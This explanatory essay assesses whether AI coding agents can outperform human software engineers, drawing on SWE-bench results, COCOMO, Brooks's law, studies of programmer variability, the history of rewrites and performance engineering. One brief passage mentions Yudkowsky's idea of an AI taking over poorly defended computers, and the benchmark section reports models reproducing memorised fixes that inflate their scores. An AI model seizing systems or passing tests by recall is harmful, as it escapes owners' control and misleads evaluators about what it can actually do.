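# Whether AI-Written Code Can Outperform Human Software Engineers, and How Much Faster Software Would Then Improve

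## What it means for machines to outperform software engineers

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. For about seventy years, people have done nearly all of it by hand, with steadily better tools for the routine tasks. In the 2020s, language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, began to do a growing share of the work. Whether they do it better than people, and how much anyone gains if they do, depends a good deal on what "better" means.

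Suppose a company runs its payroll on a program from the 1990s. The program is slow, no one who works there now understands it, and every change takes months. Could an AI system replace it with one that pays everybody the same wages, runs ten times faster and costs a tenth of what a team of engineers would charge? And if AI systems could do this for all the old software in the world, would software then go on improving faster than it does today? The example folds together four claims:

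1. AI writes code faster or more cheaply than human engineers.
2. The code that AI writes runs faster, or fails less often, than theirs.
3. AI can replace whole systems that people already depend on.
4. Doing so raises the pace of further improvement.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. A machine that writes a month's worth of code in an hour may produce the same slow program a person would have written. Another might beat expert engineers at reducing the running time of a small, well-measured routine but fail at a payroll system because no one can tell it what the system should do. And programmers could replace all existing code with code that runs ten times faster, but after that one-time gain, software might improve no faster than before.

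### Codebases, tests and coding agents

A program begins as source code, which is text in a formal language such as Python or C that other programs translate into the hardware's elementary operations. A codebase is all the source code of one program or system. It can fit on a page or run to millions of lines, more than any one person will read. Projects usually keep the codebase in a repository, which also records every past change. Someone who finds a fault reports it in an issue. To fix the fault, a contributor writes a patch and submits it as a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, then either merges the patch into the official version or asks for changes.

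A test suite is a set of programs that automatically check whether software behaves as intended. For the payroll system, one test might enter a worker with ten hours of overtime and check that the system calculates the right pay. Engineers run the suite after every change, largely to catch regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. The suite covers only the cases someone thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

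Legacy software is old software that people still use and that is expensive to change, often because its authors, tests or documentation are gone. Its owner can order a rewrite, which replaces the old code with new code. A port is a conservative rewrite that translates the program into another language but keeps its design and behaviour. A rewrite can also start from a new design, which allows more improvement but makes it easier to get the behaviour wrong.

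A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits, runs and tests code in a loop with little human input. The research institute Epoch AI describes a typical loop on its page about *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used test of such agents. The model receives a description of a fault and access to the repository. It takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, sees the output, and chooses the next action, until it submits its changes or reaches its text limit. The software that gives the model its instructions and tools is called a scaffold, and it can affect how well the model performs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. So claims about what AI can do with code are usually about a model and a scaffold together.

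### The painter without a visual cortex

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect that machines would have a large advantage at programming. He argued that humans are bad at it because our ancestors never needed to program, so we did not evolve the mental equipment for it, and practice cannot fully make up for the lack. He compared the human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, and said we write code "like an artist drawing one pixel at a time". He proposed that designers could give an AI a "codic" sense, or codic cortex, which would process code as the visual cortex processes sight.

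Yudkowsky had described what the sense should do two years earlier, in a mailing-list post titled *What is a codic cortex?* (2000). The post starts with a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The reader works out what each line should do and builds an argument that the whole program plays the game. If the argument is wrong, the program has a bug. Unless the program is very small, the reader also loses track of how the lines correspond to the purpose, and ends up reasoning about what the code should do instead of what it does.

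A codic cortex would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of working memory, and register its features before any thought about goals. A low-level feature might be a line that fetches data from a memory address without checking that the address is valid. Yudkowsky wanted such a line to stand out the way an edge does in vision. Higher-level features would include modularity, the division of a program into parts that one can change separately. He suggested running each line on perhaps a hundred well-chosen inputs and a thousand random ones to build up a statistical picture of what it does. The cortex would only perceive code, and other parts of the mind would later use those perceptions to design it.

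The 2002 paper adds a criterion for choosing the features, based on research on colour vision. Human eyes have three colour channels, too few to tell all natural surfaces apart but just enough to correct for changes in daylight, so that a surface looks the same in sun and in shade. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense exists to pick out what stays constant. For code, that means recognising the same algorithm in different texts. His example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program finds the tenth number by calling itself to find the ninth and the eighth, and so on, while an iterative program starts with the first two numbers and adds its way up. The two texts look quite different, but a codic sense should perceive them as the same thing, as we see the same chess pawn when someone tilts it.

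The example hides a large difference in speed. To compute the fortieth Fibonacci number, a simple recursive program calls itself more than 200 million times, while the iterative one needs 38 additions. Much of making programs faster is recognizing that two pieces of code compute the same thing with very different amounts of work, so a sense that could detect both would be useful.

Yudkowsky expected a sense for code to matter because an AI that had it might beat people at programming while still behind them elsewhere. He added that machines work through long chains of steps quickly and do not get bored. Optimising compilers, the programs that turn source code into efficient machine instructions, already outdo people at routine low-level tuning because they spend far more effort on each instruction than a person would. An AI that could see code might apply the same effort to the design of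 whole programs, including its own. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post on how suddenly AI might improve, Yudkowsky applied the same idea to an AI that takes over poorly defended computers. He suggested that this would take only fairly low-grade reasoning over millions of bytes of machine code, not genius.

### Skill, sense and design

A commenter under the 2008 post thought this was wrong, and held that acquired skill matters more than a dedicated sense. Painting with a brush is hardly easier than painting pixel by pixel, the commenter argued, and it does not come naturally either; artists have to learn their eye for colour and shape, and musicians their ear. Computers meanwhile paint very well, as any modern video game demonstrates. (Another commenter pointed out that the games rely on dedicated graphics hardware, which rather helps Yudkowsky.)

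Yudkowsky's own post of 2000 contains a good example in the commenter's favor. Yudkowsky wrote that Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, had no chess cortex, but had a visual cortex and had formed extremely powerful concepts about what it showed him. If long practice and a brain area that evolved for something else can take someone that far in chess, they can presumably take people far in programming too. But the comment doesn't answer the point about scale. Practice does not let anyone hold a million lines in mind, and people in every software company lose track of what they are reading in large programs. The comment is therefore a reason to expect a smaller machine advantage on small programs, but a much weaker reason to expect this on large ones.

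Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* raises a different and stronger objection to the argument. People have kept getting better at programming by inventing languages and ideas, so a few lines now do what took a whole box of punched cards in the 1970s. Machines are clearly better at detailed bookkeeping, but that does not mean they would be better at the hard part, which is designing new concepts and understanding whatever the program has to deal with. On this view, programming takes general intelligence, so a specialized faculty for code could not get far ahead of the rest of the mind. In the payroll system, for example, a machine that saw the code perfectly would know that the program rounds overtime down on Fridays, but not whether that is a bug or a union agreement.

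It is also mathematically impossible for a codic sense to fully understand all code, because no procedure can determine, for every possible program, even whether it will ever stop running. Yudkowsky more or less allowed for this in 2002, when he wrote that a codic sense that worked equally well on any program would be a sign of bad design, since vision too works only on the kinds of scenes the world actually presents.

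Today's models learned to code without a purpose-built module of this kind. They learned largely from text, and Brand and Denain note that public repositories are an important source of it. That counts against the idea that engineers would first have to work out the structure of a codic sense and build it in. It is also evidence for the commenter's side, since the models' skill is in some sense acquired. But the models may still have something like a codic sense. Yudkowsky defined it by what it perceives, and training may have produced internal features that pick out the same algorithm in two different texts. Scores on coding tests cannot settle whether it has, and they do not show that the machine's advantage comes from perception. A coding agent can also find out what a piece of code does by running it and reading the output, as human programmers do more slowly.

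### What the standard test can settle

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test that developers have quoted most often, are close to the maximum, and the test now has a poor reputation. It consists of 500 real issues from twelve public Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the codebase from before the fix, and passes if its patch satisfies hidden tests that check whether the fault is fixed and whether anything else broke. As of September 1, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 97.0% in *SWE-bench Verified*, a results table from the model evaluation company Vals AI, which has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 problems that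 one of its models did not consistently solve, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that all three leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem's wording, for some tasks.

A score of 97% is hard to reconcile with these findings. About 82 problems are defective, and a model that scores 97% fails only 15 problems in all, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 unless someone has since repaired the tests. Some of those tests check for details that the issue never mentions. For one problem, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the description, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. A model may sometimes guess such a name from the project's naming conventions, but in at least some cases it more likely remembers the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its written reasoning,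 recalled a parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

Even a score unaffected by memorisation would cover only a narrow kind of work. According to Brand and Denain, annotators judged that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need under fifteen minutes for 39% of the tasks and between fifteen minutes and an hour for another 52%. Those may be underestimates, because when METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest category, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. In figures from Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 averages under ten minutes and $1.29 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 96.4% at about ten cents a task. AI therefore looks faster and cheaper than engineers at small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects, even after a generous allowance for memorisation, if the time people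 spend checking the result is excluded.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. The figure adjusts for the reviewers' inconsistency, which was considerable, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. Some rejected patches broke other code or did not solve the problem, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and the agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would revise after comments. METR therefore does not claim to have found a fundamental limit, and better instructions might remove many of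 the complaints about style.

Harder tests of the same type do not stay hard for long. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, the successor OpenAI had recommended, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark for flaws too. Even a flawless successor in the same format would leave most of the payroll question open. The hidden tests check whether the output is right, so a patch that halved the program's speed would normally pass. Each task also comes with a codebase that works apart from the fault, a description of what is wrong, and tests that somebody has already written, whereas the owner of a legacy system often has only the codebase.

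## How productive human programmers are on large codebases

Suppose the owner of the old payroll system asks how long a team of engineers would need to rewrite it by hand. A common way to estimate this is to divide the expected number of lines in the new program by the number of lines one engineer delivers in a month.

Lines of code are a poor measure of output. An engineer who replaces 300 tangled lines with 100 clear ones has improved the program but reduced its line count by 200. People also write programs of very different lengths for the same task. In a well-known 1960s experiment, the longest program was about five times as long as the shortest, according to Cantara's *productivity factor is 5-10 fold among developers*, though some of that gap probably came from the choice of language. Jørgensen and Kitchenham point out in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*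 that people disagree about what counts as a line and how to treat reused code, so two people can get different sizes for the same program.

Estimators still use lines of code, partly because a computer can count them and partly because the alternatives have problems too. Function points, for example, measure a program's size by the inputs, outputs, queries and files it handles. Boehm and Valerdi (2008), in *Achievements and Challenges in Cocomo-Based Software Resource Estimation*, write that function points suit business software with simple internal logic but work less well for scientific and real-time programs. The US Air Force's cost-estimation manual, AFCAA (2012), still has a section on how to define a line.

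### What COCOMO predicts

The most influential formula for turning lines into effort is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981:

effort = a × (thousands of lines)^b

Effort is in person-months, and a and b depend on the type of project. If b is 1, doubling the code doubles the work. If b is above 1, each line takes more work in a large program than in a small one, which economists call a diseconomy of scale. Boehm fitted the model to 56 projects and then checked it on seven later ones. Boehm and Royce report in *Ada COCOMO and the Ada Process Model* that the estimates for these projects came within 20% of the real effort about 70% of the time. They add that the model has done about as well on most carefully collected data since then, but considerably worse on some.

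Teaching slides from RIT list the coefficients for Boehm's three types of project. "Organic" projects are small and stable, with little innovation. "Embedded" projects are the hard ones, such as real-time control software, and "semi-detached" projects fall in between. The table applies the coefficients to programs of 50,000 and 500,000 lines.

| Type of project | a | b | Person-months for 50,000 lines | Person-months for 500,000 lines | Growth in effort |
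|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 146 | 1,640 | 11 times |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 240 | 3,160 | 13 times |
| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 394 | 6,240 | 16 times |

On an embedded project, ten times the code takes about sixteen times the effort. The larger program needs 520 person-years, and each person delivers 80 lines a month, compared with 127 on the smaller one. On an organic project, each person delivers 305 lines a month on the larger program and 343 on the smaller, although Boehm meant those coefficients for programs of at most 50,000 lines. Typing 80 lines takes about an hour. The rest of the month goes into design, testing, integration and debugging.

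The estimate is very sensitive to b. Boehm and Royce work through a program of 100,000 instructions, using a = 2.8 from a version of the model that adjusts separately for factors such as staff ability. The program takes 703 person-months with b at 1.20 and 336 with b at 1.04. Estimating what human engineers would charge for a large system therefore requires knowing whether the diseconomy of scale is real.

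### Whether large programs cost more per line

Most practitioners think software has diseconomies of scale, meaning that productivity falls as projects grow. Jørgensen and Kitchenham looked informally at project-planning advice on the internet and found several signs of this belief and none of the opposite one. Kelly, in *Software diseconomies of scale*, admits that he wrote a very popular post on the subject largely on intuition and found supporting research only afterwards.

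The research as a whole is much less clear. Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite a survey of twelve studies in which b ranged from 0.66 to 1.49 and was below 1 in eight. An early formula from IBM's project data, which the University of Pittsburgh's *COCOMO* page reproduces, has a b of 0.91. If the values below 1 are right, large programs take less effort per line than small ones, contrary to what nearly everyone who has worked on a large program would expect.

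But the exponents found in these studies may depend on which variable researchers choose to predict. They normally fit a line that predicts effort from size. Predicting size from effort would give the same answer if the relationship were exact, but both measurements contain errors, and many things besides size affect effort. Jørgensen and Kitchenham give an example in which effort and size vary by the same amount (on a logarithmic scale) and have a correlation of 0.8, which is not unusual for software data. Predicting effort from size gives an exponent of 0.8, so ten times the code takes only 6.3 times the effort. Predicting size from effort also gives 0.8, but inverting that relationship gives an exponent of 1.25, so ten times the code takes almost eighteen times the effort. When they simulated data like this, the true exponent was exactly 1, meaning that effort was proportional to size.

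Real data have the same problem. Jørgensen and Kitchenham analyzed ten data sets by both methods, and the results agreed for only two, probably because those two were too small to show any departure from a straight proportion. In one of the others, the usual method showed statistically significant economies of scale and the reverse method showed significant diseconomies. The usual method never showed diseconomies in any of the ten, and the reverse method never showed economies. This seems a good reason to ignore the count of eight studies out of twelve. It doesn't show that Boehm was right, though, since the same uncertainty affects any exponent estimated from project records.

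Others have tried to reconcile the two views. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, proposed a model that allows for both increasing and decreasing returns. Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011), in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, reported that there was still no consensus. Boehm's later model, COCOMO II, which he and his colleagues calibrated on 161 projects, no longer fixes the exponent by type of project. The exponent starts at 0.91 and rises with poor ratings on five factors, such as how well the team works together and how early it deals with design risks. With the ratings in *COCOMO Quick Reference*, the exponent b ranges from 0.97 to 1.23. The sixteenfold increase is therefore best read as an estimate for a hard project with a rushed early design, while the increase for a well-run project might be close to tenfold.

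### Why adding people helps so little

The usual explanation for diseconomies of scale starts with communication. If everyone on a project has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for a hundred. According to the Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, the benefit of splitting up the work grows in proportion to n, while the effort spent on coordination grows with n². Suppose each pair uses up one hundredth of one person's time. A hundred people would then lose almost half their time to coordination and get about as much done as fifty who didn't need to coordinate. A 101st person would add nothing, and two hundred people would get almost nothing done.

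Real projects avoid this by dividing the program so that most pairs of programmers never need to talk. In Boehm and Royce's method, a small design team first fixes the interfaces, the rules by which the parts of the program call one another, and removes the biggest risks before the large team starts. They estimate that using the method fully lowers the exponent from 1.20 to 1.04. Their main example is an Air Force system planned at 500,000 lines. Two years into its three-year schedule, it had about 300,000 lines and had met all its milestones. This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak, because the system was unfinished when they wrote and they were describing their own method.

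New people also need time to become useful. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, stated what is now called Brooks's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers have to learn the system, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing the work. In his example, reprinted in Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law*, three programmers miss their first milestone, and a manager who concludes that the whole schedule was too optimistic wants to add six more. Brooks expected the larger team to deliver a worse product, later, than the original three would with a new deadline. Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* notes that he also called the law an "outrageous oversimplification". The law has little bearing on people who join a project early.

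Even developers who have been on a project for years spend much of their time understanding code. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring program comprehension*, recorded what 78 professional developers on seven projects did at their computers over 3,148 working hours, including their use of web browsers and documents, which earlier studies had mostly left out. The developers spent about 58% of their time understanding programs. The researchers inferred this from on-screen activity, so the exact figure depends on how they classified it, but earlier work had already suggested a share of up to half.

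Much less is known about how people understand a very large system as a whole. In a thesis that draws on interviews with experienced developers, Levy found very little research on whether the people who build such systems understand all of them, or what that would mean. AI agents also have to read unfamiliar code, but for the small repairs in the Vals AI results, they read the code and fix it within minutes.

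### The part of the work that faster writing can remove

If reading, designing and coordinating take most of the time, a machine that only writes code faster will help less than one might expect. Brooks made the classic version of this argument in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), which divides the difficulty of software into essential and accidental parts. The essential part is working out exactly what the program should do and how its concepts fit together, and testing that design. The accidental part is expressing the design in a programming language and making it run within the limits of the machine.

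Brooks thought that the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulty. High-level languages, which let programmers write formulas and loops instead of individual machine instructions, had raised productivity at least fivefold by most accounts. But the amount of accidental work that remains limits further gains. If a share p of the effort is accidental and a new tool reduces it to zero, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1−p). Removing half the work doubles productivity. A tenfold gain requires accidental work to be at least nine-tenths of the total, and Brooks doubted that it was.

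The study by Xia and colleagues gives a rough limit on how much a tool that only writes code could speed up developers. If the tool made everything except understanding instantaneous, the developers in the study would still need 58% of their time, so they would work only 1.7 times as fast. The limit could be even lower for larger codebases. The software author Steve McConnell, whom Jørgensen and Kitchenham cite, argues that people write each line of code at about the same rate whatever the size of the program, while other activities take a growing share of the work as programs get larger.

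However, this argument applies to tools that only write code, and reading code is not necessarily essential work. Engineers spend many hours working out what badly written functions do, and most of that work is accidental in Brooks's sense, because a clearer program would have made it unnecessary. A coding agent that reads the functions for them removes some of it. An agent that also designed and tested the program would take over essential work, and the nine-tenths argument would not limit the gain.

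Brooks did not expect artificial intelligence to bring a tenfold gain. He was writing about speech recognition, image recognition and expert systems (programs that follow rules supplied by specialists), so his reasons apply poorly to language models. His observation that much of the complexity in software is arbitrary has held up better. He explained that programs have to conform to human institutions that nobody designed to be consistent. The payroll system's Friday rounding rule may be an example.

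### How much programmers differ

The human baseline also depends on which programmers are measured. Many programmers have heard that the best are ten or even twenty-eight times as productive as the worst. The figure of twenty-eight comes from a single experiment with twelve people.

In 1966 the System Development Corporation wanted to know whether programmers work faster at a terminal that responds immediately or when they submit each job and wait for the results. Sackman, Erikson and Grant published the best-known account of the experiment in 1968. Twelve experienced programmers each wrote and debugged two programs, one to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze and one to evaluate algebraic expressions. They debugged one program at a terminal and the other with a two-hour wait for every run. The researchers were most struck by the differences between individuals. The slowest programmer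 needed 170 hours to debug one of the programs and the fastest needed 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. The version that Cantara repeats also includes ratios of about 20 to 1 for coding time and 10 to 1 for the speed of the finished programs.

Lampson (1967) was an early critic, complaining that the researchers had not considered what the numbers in their first report of the experiment meant. The most damaging evidence came from *Programmer Variability* (Dickey, 1981), which reexamined the original data. The programmer who took 170 hours was working in machine language and waiting two hours for each run, while the one who took 6 hours was using a high-level language at a terminal. After allowing for such differences, Dickey attributed only a 5 to 1 ratio to the programmers themselves. *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) made fewer corrections. Comparing only people who worked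 under the same conditions reduced the ratio to 14 to 1, and leaving out the three who used machine-level languages reduced it to 9.5 to 1.

Prechelt also objected to comparing the best with the worst, because the larger the group, the more likely it is to include someone even slower, which raises the ratio. He preferred to divide each group into a faster and a slower half and compare the typical member of each. He collected 1,491 measurements of 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments, and found that the slower half usually took about twice as long as the faster half, and the slowest quarter two to three times as long as the fastest quarter. Differences were larger when people wrote programs from scratch than when they reviewed or maintained them.

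Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses data from a later experiment by Prechelt to show how much the choice of measure matters. Among those who used Java, the slowest took 63 hours and the fastest 3.8, a ratio of 17 to 1. The programmer a quarter of the way from the slow end took only about 2.5 times as long as the one a quarter of the way from the fast end.

A twofold difference between slower and faster programmers may be too low an estimate for industry. Most of the people in Prechelt's collection were computer science students with similar training, and he warned that working programmers have more varied backgrounds. But he also cites a field study of 166 professionals from 35 organisations in which the ratio between the slower and faster halves was 1.9. Nearly all of this evidence concerns short tasks and measures only time, though some people finish early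 because they do the job badly. It is still enough to make comparisons with a single engineer unconvincing, because an AI system that takes half as long as one engineer may have beaten a typical slow programmer and only matched a typical fast one.

### What happened when people rewrote whole programs

The human record most relevant to the payroll system is that of full rewrites, which have a bad reputation. Much of that reputation comes from *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), a post that the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote on his blog, Joel on Software, as the web browser Netscape 6.0 was about to enter its first public test. Netscape had released version 4.0 almost three years earlier, skipped version 5, and lost much of its market in the meantime. Spolsky blamed the decision to rewrite the browser from scratch, which he called the worst strategic mistake a software company can make.

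Spolsky argued that programmers want to start again because code is harder to read than to write, so old code looks like a worse mess than it is. He said that when a function that ought to be simple has grown to two pages, the extra lines are bug fixes. One handles a computer that is short of memory, and another handles a user who pulls out the floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to discover, and a rewrite throws all the fixes away. During the rewrite, the company has nothing new to sell and its competitors get two or three years' head start. There is also little reason to expect a better program, since the people who learned from writing the first one have often left.

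He also thought that the usual complaints about old code have cheaper remedies. Programmers can move badly organised code around one piece at a time without breaking it. If the program is slow, the trouble normally lies in a small part, which they can rewrite alone. (He claimed that 1% of the work brings 99% of the benefit, without offering data.)

Some of these losses occur only because people write code slowly. If AI agents could rewrite a browser in a few weeks, the lost years would largely disappear, which is why the AI port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is of interest. But a fast rewrite would still discard knowledge such as the floppy-disk fix, unless a test checks for it or the new code copies the old behaviour closely enough to keep it. Spolsky's argument is therefore much stronger against fresh designs than against ports.

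The main reply to Spolsky is that the rewrite eventually worked. It produced Gecko, the engine for displaying web pages that later powered Firefox, which won back many users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Sprengers (2022), in *Things We Still Do, Twenty Years Onward*, accepts that the delay probably cost Netscape its competitive advantage but still concludes that throwing away working software is sometimes right. Both claims can be true, because the code remained useful after Netscape lost its position in the market. Neither shows what would have happened without the rewrite. Microsoft was shipping its browser with Windows, so Netscape might have lost its users anyway, and gradual repair of the old engine might have produced something as good as Gecko.

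Landley (2007), writing from an open-source perspective in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, thinks Spolsky's advice is mostly good. He notes that Linux kernel developers tend to rewrite code by changing the old code in small steps. This keeps a working version available throughout, and if a step breaks something, there is little new code to search for the cause.

Like Netscape's, the other rewrites Spolsky describes went badly. The software company Borland rewrote its spreadsheet Quattro Pro, and the new version astonished people with how few features it had. Microsoft abandoned a rewrite of Word and avoided worse damage only because it had kept developing the old version. But Spolsky chose these cases to make his point, and rewrites that go smoothly don't become famous.

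Systematic data on how often rewrites fail is hard to find. The nearest substitute is a set of surveys by the Standish Group, a consultancy, of 8,000 software projects of all kinds in 350 organisations, which Boehm and Valerdi reproduce. In 2006, 35% of projects finished on time and within budget, 46% overran, and organisations cancelled the other 19%. The figures for 2000 were 28%, 49% and 23%. Full rewrites may do worse, because nobody will switch to them until they match a working program, or better, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. The surveys don't show which. They also count a project as late when it misses its own schedule, so they partly measure how optimistic the schedules were.

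## How much faster existing software could run

Hardware limits how fast a program can run, and some programs run far below that limit. Performance engineering means changing a program so that it does the same work in less time or memory.

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known demonstration. Four lines of Python took about seven hours to multiply two large matrices (square grids of numbers), and the researchers reduced this to 0.41 seconds. The final version ran 62,806 times as fast as the Python, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*. Translating the program into C made it 47 times as fast, and adapting the C program to the processor sped it up by a further factor of about 1,300.

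### Six hours of arithmetic in under half a second

*Writing Fast Task-Parallel Code Using OpenCilk* (Schardl, 2024) goes through the same example step by step. Schardl co-wrote the original paper, but his timings come from a separate run for an MIT course, so they differ somewhat. Both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Each number in the result is the sum of 4,096 products, so the full calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications and as many additions. The program runs on a server with 18 cores, which are processing units that can work at the same time.

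| Version | Running time (seconds) | Gain at this step | Speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 times | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 times | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5 times | 118 |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 times | 385 |
| Parallel loops | 3.04 | 18 times | 6,921 |
| Tiles | 1.79 | 1.7 times | 11,772 |
| Parallel divide and conquer | 1.30 | 1.4 times | 16,197 |
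| Vector instructions from the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 times | 30,272 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 times | 53,292 |

The Python version spends roughly 900 processor clock cycles on each pair of one multiplication and one addition, although a single core could do eight such pairs in one cycle. Most of that time goes to the interpreter, the program that decodes each line of Python as the code runs. Java code is translated into machine instructions during the run, and C code is translated in advance.

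The next gain comes from reordering the program's three nested loops. Every order gives the same result, but the slowest of the six takes seventeen times as long as the fastest because of how processors fetch data. They read memory in blocks of neighbouring numbers and keep recent blocks in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the core. In the original order, the innermost loop runs down a column of the second matrix. The numbers in a column lie far apart in memory, so the processor fetches a block of eight numbers and uses only one. In a better order, the loop runs along a row and uses all eight.

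Switching on the compiler's optimisations takes a few characters on the command line. Using all 18 cores means changing one word in the outer loop, though Schardl warns that dividing a program's work among cores is "rarely this easy".

Tiles make better use of the cache. To compute one row of the result, the program must read the entire second matrix, which takes about 17 million memory accesses. A square tile of 64 by 64 contains as many results but needs only about 530,000 accesses, because each number the program reads contributes to 64 results. Divide and conquer applies the same idea at every scale. The program splits each matrix into quarters, then splits the quarters, and so on, until the pieces fit into even the smallest cache. Finally, vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

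The finished program reaches 42% of the processor's theoretical maximum. More tuning could therefore make it at most 2.4 times faster on this machine, unless someone finds an algorithm that needs fewer operations.

The factor of 60,000 is so large in large part because the starting point was plain Python. Few people who need to multiply large matrices would write the loops in Python, because they can call a library that specialists have already tuned. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) ran a smaller version of the problem on a laptop. Plain C was 237 times as fast as plain Python, and NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work, was 2,992 times as fast. According to the post, these results are exaggerated because Python suits the task so badly. On Schardl's machine, Intel's own mathematical library took 0.41 seconds, about the same as the hand-tuned program,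 so anyone already using the library would have gained almost nothing by switching. In an interview for CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, Leiserson said of the 60,000-fold speedup, "You're not going to see that on most applications".

### The Ninja gap

A program in a fast language is a fairer starting point. *Can Traditional Programming Bridge the Ninja Performance Gap for Parallel Computing Applications?* (Satish, Kim and colleagues, 2015) compared straightforward C and C++ code with the best code that experts could write. It calls the difference the "Ninja gap", after the few programmers who can get full performance out of a modern processor. The eleven tasks tested included sorting numbers, blurring images, pricing financial options and reconstructing CT scans. On a six-core processor, the experts' versions ran 24 times as fast on average, and up to 53 times as fast.

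The average is about what the hardware would suggest. The processor has six cores, and each can operate on four numbers at once, so it has 24 times the capacity of one core that handles one number at a time. The close match is partly luck, since some routines also gained from better use of the cache and others could not keep the whole processor busy. In Schardl's example, the comparable gain is about 140 times, measured from the C program after he had put the loops in a good order and switched on the compiler's optimisations, but his machine has three times as many cores. Satish and colleagues found an average gap of only 7 times on an older two-core processor, and they expected the gap to keep growing with the hardware if programmers did nothing about it.

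Most of the gap closed without extraordinary effort. When the researchers marked which loops the compiler could safely run in parallel or turn into vector instructions, the average gap fell to a factor of about 3. A few well-known changes to algorithms and data layout reduced it to 1.3. For example, the option-pricing routine originally kept all the data about each option together. Storing the same item for every option side by side let vector instructions work on several options at once, which made the routine 2.7 times faster. These changes still take some insight, but they are standard techniques that programmers can learn and reuse, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to automate them.

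Satish and colleagues chose routines that process large amounts of data and have plenty of work to do in parallel, partly because these offer the largest gains. The figure of 24 is therefore not an average for software in general.

### From one routine to a whole program

Both examples measure routines that do little except compute. A payroll system also reads files, queries a database, checks who may see what, and prints payslips. Satish and colleagues argue that their gains would carry over to full applications, since they had picked the routines where such applications spend most of their time. How well this works depends on how much "most" is, and Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the answer:

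S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of running time spent in the improved part, s is the speedup of that part, and S is the speedup of the whole program. Brooks's limit on programmers' productivity follows from the same arithmetic, with effort in place of running time.

Suppose a monthly payroll run takes 100 minutes, of which 30 go to calculating wages. If the calculation becomes ten times faster, it takes 3 minutes and the run takes 73, so the whole program is 1/(0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times faster. If an engineer made the calculation 60,000 times faster, the run would still take 70 minutes, a speedup of 1.43. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on p.

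| Share of running time improved (p) | Part becomes 10 times faster | 24 times faster | 60,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 19.5 | 99.8 |

A program can become ten times faster only if someone improves parts that take up at least 90% of its running time. This is more achievable when most of the time is spent in a small part of the code, which is true of many programs, as Spolsky claimed. Performance engineers measure where the time goes, fix the slowest part, and measure again. After each fix, the untouched parts take up a larger share of the remaining running time, so the next fix has to be somewhere else.

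### Why the slack exists

For decades, most programmers had little reason to make their code fast. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, and a slow program got faster whenever its owner bought a new computer. In a 2018 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, Leiserson said that for many years there had been no real point in working too hard on performance. Tuning code for speed also tended to make it unreadable.

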